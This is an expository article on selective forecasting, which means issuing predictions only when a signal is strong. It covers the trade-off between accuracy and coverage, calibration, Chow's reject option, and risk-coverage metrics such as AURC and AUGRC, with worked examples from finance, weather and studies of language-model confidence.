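# Selective forecasting: acting only on strong signals, and the trade-off between accuracy and coverage

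## What it means to forecast only on strong signals

Selective forecasting means issuing a prediction only when the signal is strong and issuing none otherwise, which is called abstention. The forecaster can be a person or a computer model, and the cases might be daily moves in a share price, monthly temperatures in a city, or election results. Most forecasters issue a prediction for every case. Abstaining when the signal is weak usually raises the share of issued forecasts that turn out right, but it always reduces the number of forecasts.

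Abstaining makes sense when a wrong forecast does more harm than a missing one. *Learning with Rejection*, a paper on classifiers that may decline to answer, gives a further medical test and a call passed from an automated telephone system to a human agent as typical consequences of abstaining. Both are a nuisance, but a wrong diagnosis is worse. In other settings, a missing forecast is a bigger problem. A farmer who must decide this week whether to plant gets little help from a forecaster who makes a forecast only one week in ten.

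### From signal to forecast or silence

The procedure starts with a signal, the number a forecasting method produces for a case. The signal's sign gives the direction of the forecast. If the method predicts the move in a share price, a signal of +0.9 points to a rise and one of −0.8 to a fall. The signal's intensity is its distance from neutral, so −0.8 is stronger than +0.7. Some methods produce a probability instead, and neutral is then 50%. A 5% chance of rain is therefore as strong a signal as a 95% chance, but in the opposite direction.

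The next step is to set a threshold, the minimum intensity at which the forecaster will issue a forecast. A signal at or above the threshold becomes a forecast of "up" or "down", depending on its sign, and a signal below it produces no forecast. Here are ten invented cases, in order of intensity. A hit is a case where the price moved in the direction of the sign.

| Case | Signal | Direction of the signal | What the price did | Result |
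|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.9 | up | rose | hit |
| 2 | −0.8 | down | fell | hit |
| 3 | +0.7 | up | rose | hit |
| 4 | −0.6 | down | rose | miss |
| 5 | +0.5 | up | rose | hit |
| 6 | +0.4 | up | rose | hit |
| 7 | −0.3 | down | rose | miss |
| 8 | −0.2 | down | fell | hit |
| 9 | +0.1 | up | fell | miss |
| 10 | −0.05 | down | rose | miss |

A forecaster with no threshold issues all ten forecasts and gets six right, or 60%. With a threshold of 0.5, five forecasts remain and four of them are right, or 80%. With a threshold of 0.7, three remain and all three are right.

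A threshold can be a fixed signal strength or a rank. In the table, "issue at 0.5 or above" and "issue the strongest half" pick out the same five cases, but they may pick different ones from the next ten. If those ten came in a quiet month with no signal above 0.3, the fixed rule would produce no forecasts and the ranking rule would still produce five. *Deep Learning Meets Teleconnections* (2025), a study of European winter weather, uses a ranking rule in which a prediction qualifies when its certainty is above the 90th percentile.

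Strength can also be measured in ways other than intensity. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) divide a system that can abstain into a predictor, which makes the forecast, and a rejector, which determines whether the forecast is issued. A threshold on intensity is a rejector that depends on the predictor's own output, but a rejector can also be a separate model. In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to estimate the likely size of the forecasting error from the recent history of a series, so the system can abstain before making a forecast. The predictor and rejector can also be a single model. In *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems*, Barnes and Barnes (2021) gave a neural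 network an extra output that means "I don't know" and trained it to use that output for a chosen fraction of cases.

The choice matters because forecasts go wrong for different reasons. Hendrickx and colleagues separate ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right relationship between inputs and outcome, from novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. Intensity is a reasonable guide when similar past cases had different outcomes, since a good method will then produce a signal near neutral, but it is a poor guide to novelty. A model trained only on calm markets may produce a signal of +0.9 in the first week of a crash, and a threshold on intensity will let that forecast through.

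### Scoring a forecaster who abstains

Coverage is the share of all cases for which the forecaster issues a forecast, so five forecasts on the ten cases above give a coverage of 50%. The hit rate is the share of issued forecasts that got the direction right. When the forecaster has abstained on some cases, it is called the selective hit rate, which is 80% for those five forecasts. Neither number means much alone, since a single lucky forecast gives a selective hit rate of 100%.

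Selective risk is the average loss over the cases that the forecaster did not abstain on. If a miss costs 1 and a hit costs 0, the top five cases have a selective risk of 20%, which is one minus the selective hit rate. The loss can be something else, such as the error in degrees: two issued temperature forecasts that are off by 1 and 3 degrees have a selective risk of 2 degrees. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, put this in a formula. Let g equal 1 for a case with a forecast and 0 for a case without one. Coverage is the average of g over all cases, and risk is

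risk = (average of loss × g) ÷ (average of g).

For the top five cases, the score is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. Cases with g = 0 add nothing to the numerator or denominator, so the score does not penalize the forecaster for abstaining, however many cases go without a forecast.

The base rate is how often an outcome happens in a given set of cases. In the table, the price rose seven times out of ten, so a forecaster who ignored the signals and always predicted a rise would have scored 70%, ten points better than one who followed the signals on the full set.

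A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about 14 of the 20 days to which they gave a 70% chance of rain. To check the ten cases, suppose that a signal s stands for a probability of (1 + s) ÷ 2 that the price will rise, so that +0.9 means 95% and −0.8 means 10%. The forecaster then claims, on average, a 73% chance of being right but is right 60% of the time, which suggests overconfidence, though ten cases are weak evidence.

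Halving every signal in the table would bring the average claimed probability down to 61%, close to the actual hit rate. But it wouldn't change the order of the cases, so the strongest five would be the same, with the same four hits. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) makes this point in general: calibration methods that only rescale a model's scores rarely change their ranking, and so do little for its accuracy at a given coverage. Calibration does give the threshold a meaning, though. According to *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026), once a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the probability of its top choice is the best score to set a threshold on.

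The Brier score evaluates the probabilities themselves by averaging the squared gap between each forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25. With the same conversion from signals to probabilities, the ten cases score about 0.20. Case 4, a strong signal that pointed the wrong way, accounts for nearly a third of the total. A constant forecast of 70% would score 0.21, slightly worse than the signals, although it has a higher hit rate. A forecaster can therefore do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

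### Warnings and prediction intervals

Two other practices use the same vocabulary and are easy to confuse with selective forecasting.

A yes-or-no warning system differs from selective forecasting because it treats a weak signal as a "no". A flood agency might issue a warning whenever the chance of a flood reaches 30%. When the chance is 10%, the agency issues no warning, and the public takes that as a forecast of no flood. Anyone who scores the agency does the same, and counts a flood without a warning against it. A selective forecaster who sees a weak signal makes no forecast, and so can be neither right nor wrong.

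Suppose a service warns of a price rise whenever the signal in the table is +0.5 or higher. It warns in cases 1, 3 and 5, correctly each time. Its silence in the other seven cases amounts to a forecast of "no rise", which is right in cases 2, 8 and 9, so it gets six out of ten correct at full coverage. The selective forecaster with a threshold of 0.5 gets 80% correct at half the coverage. In case 6 the signal was +0.4, which points to a rise, and the price did rise. This counts as an error for the warning service but doesn't affect the selective forecaster's accuracy, because it made no forecast.

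The other source of confusion is the prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as "between 18 and 24 degrees, with 90% probability". Statisticians also use "coverage" for the share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals. A forecaster who publishes a 90% interval every day has full coverage in the selective sense, regardless of how many outcomes fall inside the intervals.

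The width of a prediction interval is one candidate for the strength score. The model would abstain whenever the interval is wide, but this rule needs the same testing as any other. Inácio and colleagues object that intervals are designed to quantify uncertainty, not to decide which forecasts to reject. A wide interval does not have to come with a large error, and a narrow one can occur in the very conditions that the model always gets wrong. For example, a model that cannot predict heatwaves may give a range of 20 to 22 degrees throughout one.

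### Where the idea came from

The formal study of abstention began with machines that read print. In 1957 C. K. Chow published *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, about reading numerals and symbols printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. Poor printing and electrical noise could make one character look like another, so Chow let the machine reject a character instead of identifying it.

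In one simple version of the rule, the machine scores how well the mark on the paper matches each character, and rejects the mark if the second-best score exceeds a set fraction of the best. With that fraction at 0.9, scores of 50 for a "3" and 47 for an "8" lead to a reject, while scores of 50 and 20 lead to a "3". The gap between the best and second-best scores plays the same role as signal intensity in a forecast of direction. Chow then derived the optimal rule from the costs of an error, a reject and a correct reading.

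The sequel, Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), dealt with the correct readings lost through rejection. A rejected character goes to a second scan or a human inspector, but the machine would have read some of these characters correctly. The number of errors avoided is therefore usually smaller than the number of characters rejected. In the ten-case table, a threshold of 0.5 removes three misses (cases 7, 9 and 10) and two hits (cases 6 and 8).

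Chow also worked through an example of two equally common classes whose measurements follow bell curves of equal width around different centres. The best rule leaves a measurement unclassified if it is within a certain distance of the midpoint between the centres. Both classes produce measurements near the midpoint about equally often, so a measurement there gives almost no information about which class it came from. This is the simplest justification for ignoring signals close to neutral.

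Hendrickx and colleagues list Flores (1958) and Hellman (1970) alongside Chow among the early work. Much later, El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the name "selective classification" for classification with a reject option, and asked which combinations of risk and coverage any method could reach. They gave special attention to guaranteeing zero errors when the data contain no noise. A learner that chooses among a finite number of candidate rules can do this and still classify a guaranteed share of cases. If the candidates are all the linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, then for some distributions of cases it can guarantee zero errors only by abstaining on everything. The 100% hit rate on the top three cases in the table describes only those past cases and does not guarantee the same accuracy on future ones.

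Meteorologists came to the same practice through physics and call it "forecasts of opportunity". Because the atmosphere is chaotic, skilful forecasts are generally very hard to make beyond about two weeks ahead. But some states of the ocean and atmosphere make what follows more predictable than usual. The best-known example is El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific. In *Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks*, Barnes, Toms and colleagues (2020) used a neural network's confidence to find such states. The network's hit rate for temperatures near Seattle was 62% over all test cases and 82% over the tenth in which it was most confident.

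*Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (2022) uses the related phrase "windows of opportunity" for periods when observable climate conditions suggest that a particular forecaster will do better than usual. Anyone can check for a condition such as El Niño, whereas a neural network's confidence comes only from the network, and is useful only if it rises when the network is more likely to be right.

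### Two questions

The first thing to check about any selective forecaster is whether its stronger signals are more often correct. In the table they generally are. Four of the five strongest signals were right, compared with two of the five weakest, though the strong signal in case 4 was wrong and the weak one in case 8 was right. If the correct forecasts had been spread at random across the ten cases, raising the threshold would have reduced coverage without improving accuracy on average.

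Higher accuracy on fewer cases does not necessarily mean more skill, because the cases that pass the threshold may be easier to predict. The price rose in four of the five strongest cases, so a forecaster who always predicted a rise would have matched the 80% accuracy without using the signals. In the three strongest cases, forecasts based on the signals were right three times and that rule was right twice, but a forecaster tossing a coin would also get all three right one time in eight.

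## Why strong signals are right more often, and when they are not

A signal mixes information about the outcome with noise. If the noise is about the same size in every case, it rarely produces a strong signal by itself, so the direction of a strong signal is more reliable than that of a weak one. If the size of the noise varies from case to case, the strongest signals can be the least reliable, because unusually large noise can also produce a strong signal.

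### Steady noise

The simplest model treats the signal and the outcome as jointly normal: each follows a bell curve centred on zero, and a correlation r links them. If r is 0, the signal carries no information, and if r is 1, it predicts the outcome exactly. Measure both in units of their own standard deviation, and call the signal z and the outcome y. Then

y = r × z + √(1 − r²) × e,

where e is noise with a standard deviation of 1 that has nothing to do with the signal. The first term is the part of the outcome that the signal predicts, and the second is everything it misses.

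Suppose z is positive, so the forecast is "up". The forecast is right if y is also positive, which happens when e is greater than −rz/√(1 − r²). Negative signals work the same way in mirror image, so for a signal of any sign

hit rate at z = Φ(r|z| / √(1 − r²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At z = 0 this is 50%, a coin toss, and it rises steadily as the signal moves away from neutral. With r = 0.1, a signal one standard deviation from neutral is right 54.0% of the time, and a signal three standard deviations away is right 61.8% of the time. The expected move in the forecast direction, r|z|, grows with the signal too, which matters to anyone betting on it.

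The overall hit rate is the average of this formula over all signals, and geometry gives it directly. Treat z and e as the coordinates of a point on a map. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and y is its position along a second axis, set at an angle to the z axis whose cosine is r. The forecast is right when the point is on the positive side of both axes or the negative side of both. These directions make up a fixed share of the full circle:

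overall hit rate = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, trace the result to an identity Sheppard published in 1899. They use it to convert a correlation to the hit rate that financial forecasters usually report. A correlation of r = 0.1 gives a hit rate of 53.2%. Acting only on signals above a threshold raises the hit rate as follows.

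| Cases kept | Weakest signal kept, in standard deviations | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 53.2% |
| Strongest half | 0.67 | 55.1% |
| Strongest tenth | 1.64 | 58.2% |
| Strongest hundredth | 2.58 | 61.4% |

This improvement of about eight percentage points requires the forecaster to give up 99 forecasts in 100. A correlation of 0.1, which means that the signal accounts for 1% of the variance in the outcome, is not unusually low for finance. Pfeffer, Kruijssen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the CZAR Loss*, put the share of the variance in financial returns that machine-learning models can predict at a few percent at most. A threshold improves accuracy much more when the signal is better. With r = 0.5, the hit rate rises from 66.7% on all cases to about 88% on the strongest tenth.

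### Signals that are already probabilities

The confidence of a forecast is the probability it gives to the outcome it favours, so a 20% chance of rain is a forecast of no rain with 80% confidence. If the forecaster is well calibrated, the expected hit rate on any set of forecasts chosen by confidence equals their average confidence. A threshold removes the least confident forecasts, so those that remain have a higher average confidence and a higher expected hit rate than the full set.

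If a calibrated forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its confidence runs evenly from 50% to 100%, and its hit rate on all cases is 75%. Now suppose it issues only forecasts of 0.2 or lower, or 0.8 or higher.

| Cases | Share of all cases | Hit rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 75% | 0.167 |
| Issued (up to 0.2, or 0.8 and above) | 40% | 90% | 0.087 |
| Not issued | 60% | 65% | 0.220 |

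The hit rate rises by 15 points and the Brier score falls by almost half, although the forecaster knows no more about any case than before. The threshold only separated the easy cases from the hard ones, so the weighted average hit rate of the last two rows is still 75%.

The effect of a threshold depends on how widely the probabilities are spread. In the normal model with r = 0.1, the probability of a rise is between 40% and 60% in almost 99% of cases. With the same thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, that forecaster would issue practically no forecasts, because a probability of 0.8 would require a signal more than eight standard deviations from neutral.

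The argument also depends on the forecaster being calibrated on the kind of case being forecast, which good calibration on average does not guarantee. *Jev-ToM* (2026) applied a single confidence threshold of 0.90 to 11,117 answers that an AI model called Jev gave on tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people know and believe. A calibrated model would get at most 10% of the retained answers wrong. Jev met that standard on seven of the tests, including ToMATO, where the threshold retained about 47% of the answers and 1.8% of those were wrong. On SimpleToM, 34.9% of the retained answers were wrong, although the threshold was the same and coverage was again about 47%.

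### Noise that comes in bursts

The normal model assumes that the noise has the same spread in every case. Suppose instead that the data feed is faulty in 5% of cases. The signal is the outcome plus noise, and the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 10 in the faulty cases and 1 in the rest.

The correlation between signal and outcome is 0.71 with a working feed, which gives a hit rate of 75%, and about 0.1 with a faulty feed, which gives 53%. The overall hit rate is about 74%, so the fault is barely noticeable. But about 3% of signals are beyond ±5, and nearly 99% of those come from the faulty feed, because a working feed almost never produces a number that large. The hit rate on these strongest signals is therefore only about 55%.

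| Size of the signal | Chance that its direction is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 54% |

A threshold of 2 gives a hit rate of 87% on 19% of cases. Raising it to 5 lowers the hit rate to 55% and the coverage to 3% of cases.

The chance of getting an outcome's direction right therefore depends on the outcome's expected size relative to the uncertainty around it, not on the signal's size alone. If the outcome, given everything the forecaster knows, follows a bell curve with expected value m and standard deviation s, that chance is Φ(|m|/s). When a working feed gives a reading of 5, the expected outcome is 2.5 and the remaining uncertainty is 0.7, so the direction is almost certain. When a faulty feed gives the same reading, the expected outcome is 0.05 and the remaining uncertainty is about 1, so the forecaster gets the direction right 52%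 of the time.

In the normal model with steady noise, s is the same for every case, so ranking by size gives the same order as ranking by this ratio. When noise varies, a forecaster who can tell which feed is faulty should rank by the ratio. One who can't tell can still learn from past results that readings beyond about 4 are suspect, and abstain on very strong signals as well as weak ones.

### Ranking and calibration

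The gain in accuracy from a threshold depends on the order of the cases, not on the probabilities attached to them, as the halved signals in the ten-case table showed. Accurate probabilities would help with the faulty feed, but only because they would rank a reading of 10 below a reading of 3.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives the highest hit rate that any ranking of forecasts can achieve. Suppose a forecaster is right in a share *a* of all cases. A perfect ranking would put every correct forecast ahead of every wrong one, so the hit rate would be 100% at any coverage up to *a*, and *a* divided by the coverage beyond that. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time could at best have a hit rate of 100% at 60% coverage and 75% at 80%.

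Real forecasters fall well short of this. The normal forecaster with r = 0.1 could in principle be right on all of the strongest half of cases, but is right on 55.1% of them. Rabanser and Papernot show that, apart from the effect of a limited sample, the shortfall is at most the sum of three errors: the randomness that no model could predict, the gap between the model and the best possible model, and the error in the ranking itself. For the normal forecaster, the shortfall is all randomness, because no other use of the signal would order the cases better. With the faulty feed, much of it is ranking error, which the forecaster could fix.

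Ranking and calibration can move in opposite directions. *SanSi* (2026) describes an AI model that runs a question through the same layers up to eight times, revising its answer on each pass. On 8,879 questions, its average error rate across all levels of coverage fell from 22.0% after the first pass to 12.2% after the third and 10.9% after the eighth. After the third pass, its calibration worsened because its probabilities became too confident. Part of the improvement in error rate came from more correct answers, but the model also kept ranking its right answers ahead of its wrong ones as its calibration worsened.

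The size of a forecaster's errors is a misleading guide to how often it gets the direction right. Pfeffer and colleagues simulated a forecaster whose predictions were a tenth of the true return plus noise half as large as a typical return. By their formula, it gets the direction right about 56% of the time. Yet its mean squared error was 1.079, worse than the 1.007 from always predicting zero. Choosing between the two by squared error would therefore favor always predicting zero, which never gives a direction.

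### Hit rates measured by signal strength

Tepelyan (2025), in *Enhancing OHLC Data with Timing Features*, gives one of the clearest measurements, using one-minute summaries of 2021 trading in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares. A neural network took the previous 20 minutes of trading in a share as input and predicted how its volume-weighted average price would change in the next minute. Tepelyan trained the network on data up to early August, tuned it on the following three months, and tested it on November 8 to December 31. He sorted the test predictions into ten equal groups by the size of the predicted move.

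The table below compares the results with what the normal model gives. The network explained 37% of the variance in the test period, a correlation of about 0.61.

| Tenth of predictions, by size | Hit rate in the test period | Normal model with r = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 52.9% | 52% |
| 2 | 58.6% | 56% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 60% |
| 4 | 67.9% | 64% |
| 5 | 71.8% | 68% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 72% |
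| 7 | 78.9% | 77% |
| 8 | 81.4% | 81% |
| 9 | 84.4% | 87% |
| 10 (largest) | 88.2% | 94% |
| All | 72.3% | 71% |

The hit rate rises at every step, and keeping only the strongest half would have raised it from 72.3% to 81.7%. But the largest predictions were right less often than the normal model implies, while those in the middle were right more often. This is probably because many of the largest predictions came in turbulent minutes, when the noise was also larger. If so, this is a mild version of the faulty feed. The network also estimated the uncertainty of each prediction, so the predictions could have been ranked by size relative to uncertainty, but Tepelyan's table ranks them by size alone.

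These hit rates are far higher than we should expect for share prices in general. An average price lags behind the latest price, so if a share climbs during one minute, it ends the minute above that minute's average, and the next minute's average will probably be higher too. Tepelyan points out that a trader can't easily profit from this, because they would need to have already bought near the old average.

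Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, found a similar pattern in the confidence of a large language model. They gave GPT-4o 100,000 news items about individual companies, published between October 2023 and December 2024, after the model's training data ended. The model had to answer "A" if the news was good for the share price and "B" if it was bad. The researchers measured its confidence from the probability it assigned to each letter before choosing one, rather than by asking how sure it was. They defined "inner confidence" as the distance of that probability from 50%. The model matched the direction of the share price about 51% of the time in the fifth of items with the lowest inner confidence and 64.7% of the time in the highest fifth, a difference far too large to be chance.

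This test measures classification more than forecasting. The news came out between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., but the researchers compared the answers with the price move over the whole trading day, including the hours before publication. Some articles may have described a move that had already happened. The ranking is still informative, and Chen and colleagues rely on it rather than on the level of the probabilities because language models tend to be overconfident.

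A model's stated confidence is less reliable. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same news item repeatedly, its stated confidence was about 0.03 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 when it answered "A" than when it answered "B". The news was identical, so the difference doesn't help a forecaster judge whether the answer is right.

People can be poor judges of their own reliability as well. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts judged social-science research and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Across 384 ratings, their average confidence was 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Leaving out their least confident judgements would have done little to improve accuracy.

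Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, ran twelve models that measure the tone of a text on 221 earnings announcements from 15 large US companies. They split the announcements into four groups by how far earnings beat or missed analysts' forecasts. Tone pointed in the right direction much more often for the biggest beats and misses than for the results in between. Because the groups are based on the size of the earnings surprise rather than the strength of the tone, this result doesn't show whether stronger tone signals are right more often.

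These groups are defined by the size of the outcome rather than the size of the signal. The normal model is symmetric in the two, so the hit rate for an outcome of size |y| is Φ(r|y|/√(1 − r²)), the same formula with y in place of z. The direction of a large surprise is easier to predict for the same reason that strong signals are more reliable. But nobody knows the size of a surprise before the announcement, so a forecaster can't use it to decide when to abstain. None of the twelve models' scores was significantly associated with the next day's share price.

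Outside finance, *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) tested an AI model on questions about hazardous knowledge. Removing the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence raised accuracy from 85.2% to 97.1% in biology and from 63.4% to 78.9% in cybersecurity. However, the error rate among answers with confidence above 90% varied between tests. It was 3.9% in biology and 38.1% on a test about scientific papers, although the second figure is noisy because it comes from only 21 answers.

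### Confidence that points the wrong way

In all these studies, stronger signals were at worst uninformative. But a forecaster can also be wrong most often when most confident, and abstaining on weak signals then lowers accuracy.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked out when acting only on strong signals improves accuracy. They define a prediction's margin as its confidence, with a positive sign if the prediction is right and a negative sign if it is wrong. A confidence threshold removes the predictions whose margins are close to zero. If the margins follow a bell curve, or any of a broad family of symmetric shapes, raising the threshold always improves accuracy when accuracy at full coverage is above 50%, and always worsens it when accuracy at full coverage is below 50%.

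For example, suppose the margins have a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.5. Accuracy is 69% with no threshold and 82% with a threshold of 1. If the average is −0.5, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%. The faulty feed is right 74% of the time but still fails at high thresholds, so its margins can't meet the theorem's conditions. Its noise bursts produce too many large errors.

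A forecaster who is wrong more than half the time on a question with two possible answers would normally notice and reverse the forecasts. Such errors are harder to notice when they are concentrated in one group within a larger set that the forecaster mostly gets right. Jones and colleagues trained standard image and text models on five datasets and tracked the group on which each model did worst. In one dataset, CelebA, the task was to identify hair colour in about 200,000 photos of celebrities. Hair colour is related to gender in these photos, and the model learned to use gender as a shortcut. In the group where the shortcut failed, the model was wrong more than half the time, and the more confident it was, the more likely it was to be wrong. Raising the confidence threshold improved average accuracy but lowered accuracy for that group.

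The same thing could happen to a forecaster who has learned that interest-rate cuts lift share prices. The forecaster would be most confident after a large cut, but would do worst when the cut was a response to a recession. The average hit rate over many years might not show this at all. In a milder case, on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a threshold that halved coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group, but from 77% to 95% on the next-worst.

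*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a more extreme case that turned out to be a mistake. Cacioli gave 524 questions to each of 20 language models. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right, which produced four levels of confidence. Most models became more accurate at lower coverage. But the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, appeared to fall from 85.3% on all questions to 55.1% on the 30% in which it was most confident, and to 11.3% on the top 10%.

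Cacioli withdrew the result in November 2026, in a corrected version of *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026). In one part of the test, DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 71 of the 72 questions that called for a written answer. The test software filled in "keep" and "bet" by default, and the grading counted each refusal as an error, so the model appeared to make 71 confident mistakes. Like the values from the faulty feed, these defaults were extreme but carried no information.

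The corrected analysis leaves out that part of the test, and 452 questions remain. DeepSeek-R1 got six of them wrong, and its accuracy stays near 98% at every level of coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 92.9% on all questions to 96.9% on the half in which it was most confident. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved only from 94.7% to 95.0%, because it kept almost every answer, right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, withdrew 95% of its correct answers. The 24 answers it kept were all right, so acting only on those would have given perfect accuracy at about 5% coverage. It bet on five of its six errors but on only 39% of its correct answers, which hints that it was more confident when it was wrong, but six errors are too few to be sure.

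In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models for a confidence score from 0 to 100 on up to 1,500 exam-style questions each. The study then estimated, for each model, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% means the scores are useless for ranking. DeepSeek-R1 reached 77%. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, was at 50% and gave a score of exactly 100 on 96% of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 89% on applied and professional subjects but 49% on natural science, so a threshold on its confidence would have helped only with the applied and professional questions.

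## Measuring the trade-off between accuracy and coverage

Each threshold gives one coverage and one hit rate. In the ten-case table, the strongest five forecasts are right 80% of the time and the strongest eight are right 75% of the time, and neither figure alone describes the forecaster. The risk-coverage curve shows the results for every possible threshold, so it measures the ranking of the forecasts separately from the choice of threshold.

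### Tracing the curve

To trace the curve, a forecaster sorts the past cases from the strongest signal to the weakest and admits them one at a time in that order until all are included. After admitting each case, the forecaster records the coverage and the selective risk, which here is the share of admitted forecasts that missed. The misses in the ten-case table are cases 4, 7, 9 and 10.

| Cases admitted | Coverage | Misses so far | Selective risk | Selective risk if all hits came first |
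|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 16.7% | 0% |
| 7 | 70% | 2 | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% | 40% |

The risk jumps at each miss and falls gradually with each hit. Plotting the hit rate instead of the risk flips the curve upside down and gives the accuracy-coverage curve.

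The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) reduces all this to one number. If R₁ is the selective risk after admitting one case, R₂ after two, and so on up to N cases, then

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) ÷ N.

For the ten cases this is about 0.189, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the number as an estimate of the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked uniformly at random.

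Two reference values help to judge whether an AURC of 0.189 is good. A forecaster who abstains at random removes hits and misses in proportion on average, so the expected risk stays at 40% at every coverage and the expected AURC is 0.4. A risk curve below 40% means that forecasts with stronger signals were right more often. A perfect ordering of the same forecasts, with all six hits ahead of the four misses, has an AURC of 0.113. This is above zero because the highest coverage levels still include the misses.

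The ten-case forecaster's area is 0.076 above that of the perfect ordering, a difference called the excess AURC. Because these areas depend on how often a forecaster is right overall, *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes a rescaling that sets the perfect ordering to 0 and the random one to 1. The ten cases score 0.26 on this scale, so ranking them by signal strength achieves about three-quarters of the possible improvement over a random ordering.

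### A test to run before choosing a strength score

The perfect ordering is also the ceiling described in the previous section: with a share p of all forecasts right, the hit rate at coverage c is at most p/c. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, use this ceiling as a feasibility test. To reach a hit rate of τ at coverage c, a forecaster needs

p ≥ τ × c,

because the issued forecasts must contain τ × c × N hits and only p × N exist. A trader who wants to be right 90% of the time on 60% of days needs an overall hit rate of at least 54%. The normal forecaster with r = 0.1 is right 53.2% of the time, so no threshold or strength score will get it there.

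Jiang and colleagues ran the test on AI models that diagnose rare diseases from a patient's recorded findings. On the rarest diseases, the best of eight small open-weight models put the correct diagnosis first in 4.6% of cases. At 10% coverage its accuracy could be at most 46%, so it could not reach a target of 50% however good its confidence scores were. The remaining options were a more accurate model, an easier target, or a looser definition of success. When a correct diagnosis anywhere in the top five counted as a success, the test ruled out only four of the eight models.

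A target that passes the test may still be out of reach for a real strength score, as with the normal forecaster in the previous section. For forecasts of direction, where even a coin toss is right half the time, the test mostly rejects ambitious targets at high coverage.

### Misses among the strongest signals

AURC gives much more weight to a miss near the top of the ranking than to one near the bottom. A miss at rank t raises the selective risk at every later point on the curve, and raises it most at the early points, where few other cases dilute it. Its total contribution is

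(1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N) ÷ N.

With ten cases, a miss adds 0.293 to the AURC at rank 1, 0.110 at rank 4 and 0.010 at rank 10. Case 4 accounts for 58% of the AURC of 0.189. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derived the weight of a miss for an unlimited number of cases. It is −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with weaker signals, and it averages 1. The weight is 0.7 for a miss on a median signal and 4.6 for a miss at the 99th percentile, and it grows without limit as G approaches 1.

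Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this makes AURC unsuitable for comparing methods, because a forecaster can get worse in every respect and still score better. In the invented example below, each forecaster makes 20 forecasts.

| Forecaster | Ranks of the misses | Hit rate on all cases | Chance that a hit outranks a miss | AURC |
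|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 19, 20 | 85% | 67% | 0.188 |
| B | 5, 12, 15, 18 | 80% | 63% | 0.130 |

Forecaster A is right more often and ranks its forecasts better, but AURC prefers B because A's single strongest signal was wrong.

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalized risk, which divides the number of misses among issued forecasts by the number of all cases instead of the number of issued forecasts. It is the chance that a new case gets a forecast that turns out wrong. For the ten cases, generalized risk is 0%, 0%, 0%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 40% as coverage rises from 10% to 100%. The average of these values, 0.14, is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). A miss now adds 0.10 at rank 1, 0.07 at rank 4 and 0.01 at rank 10, falling by 0.01 with each rank.

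AUGRC also has a simple formula. If p is the overall hit rate and A is the chance that a randomly chosen hit has a stronger signal than a randomly chosen miss, then

AUGRC = (1 − A) × p × (1 − p) + (1 − p)² ÷ 2.

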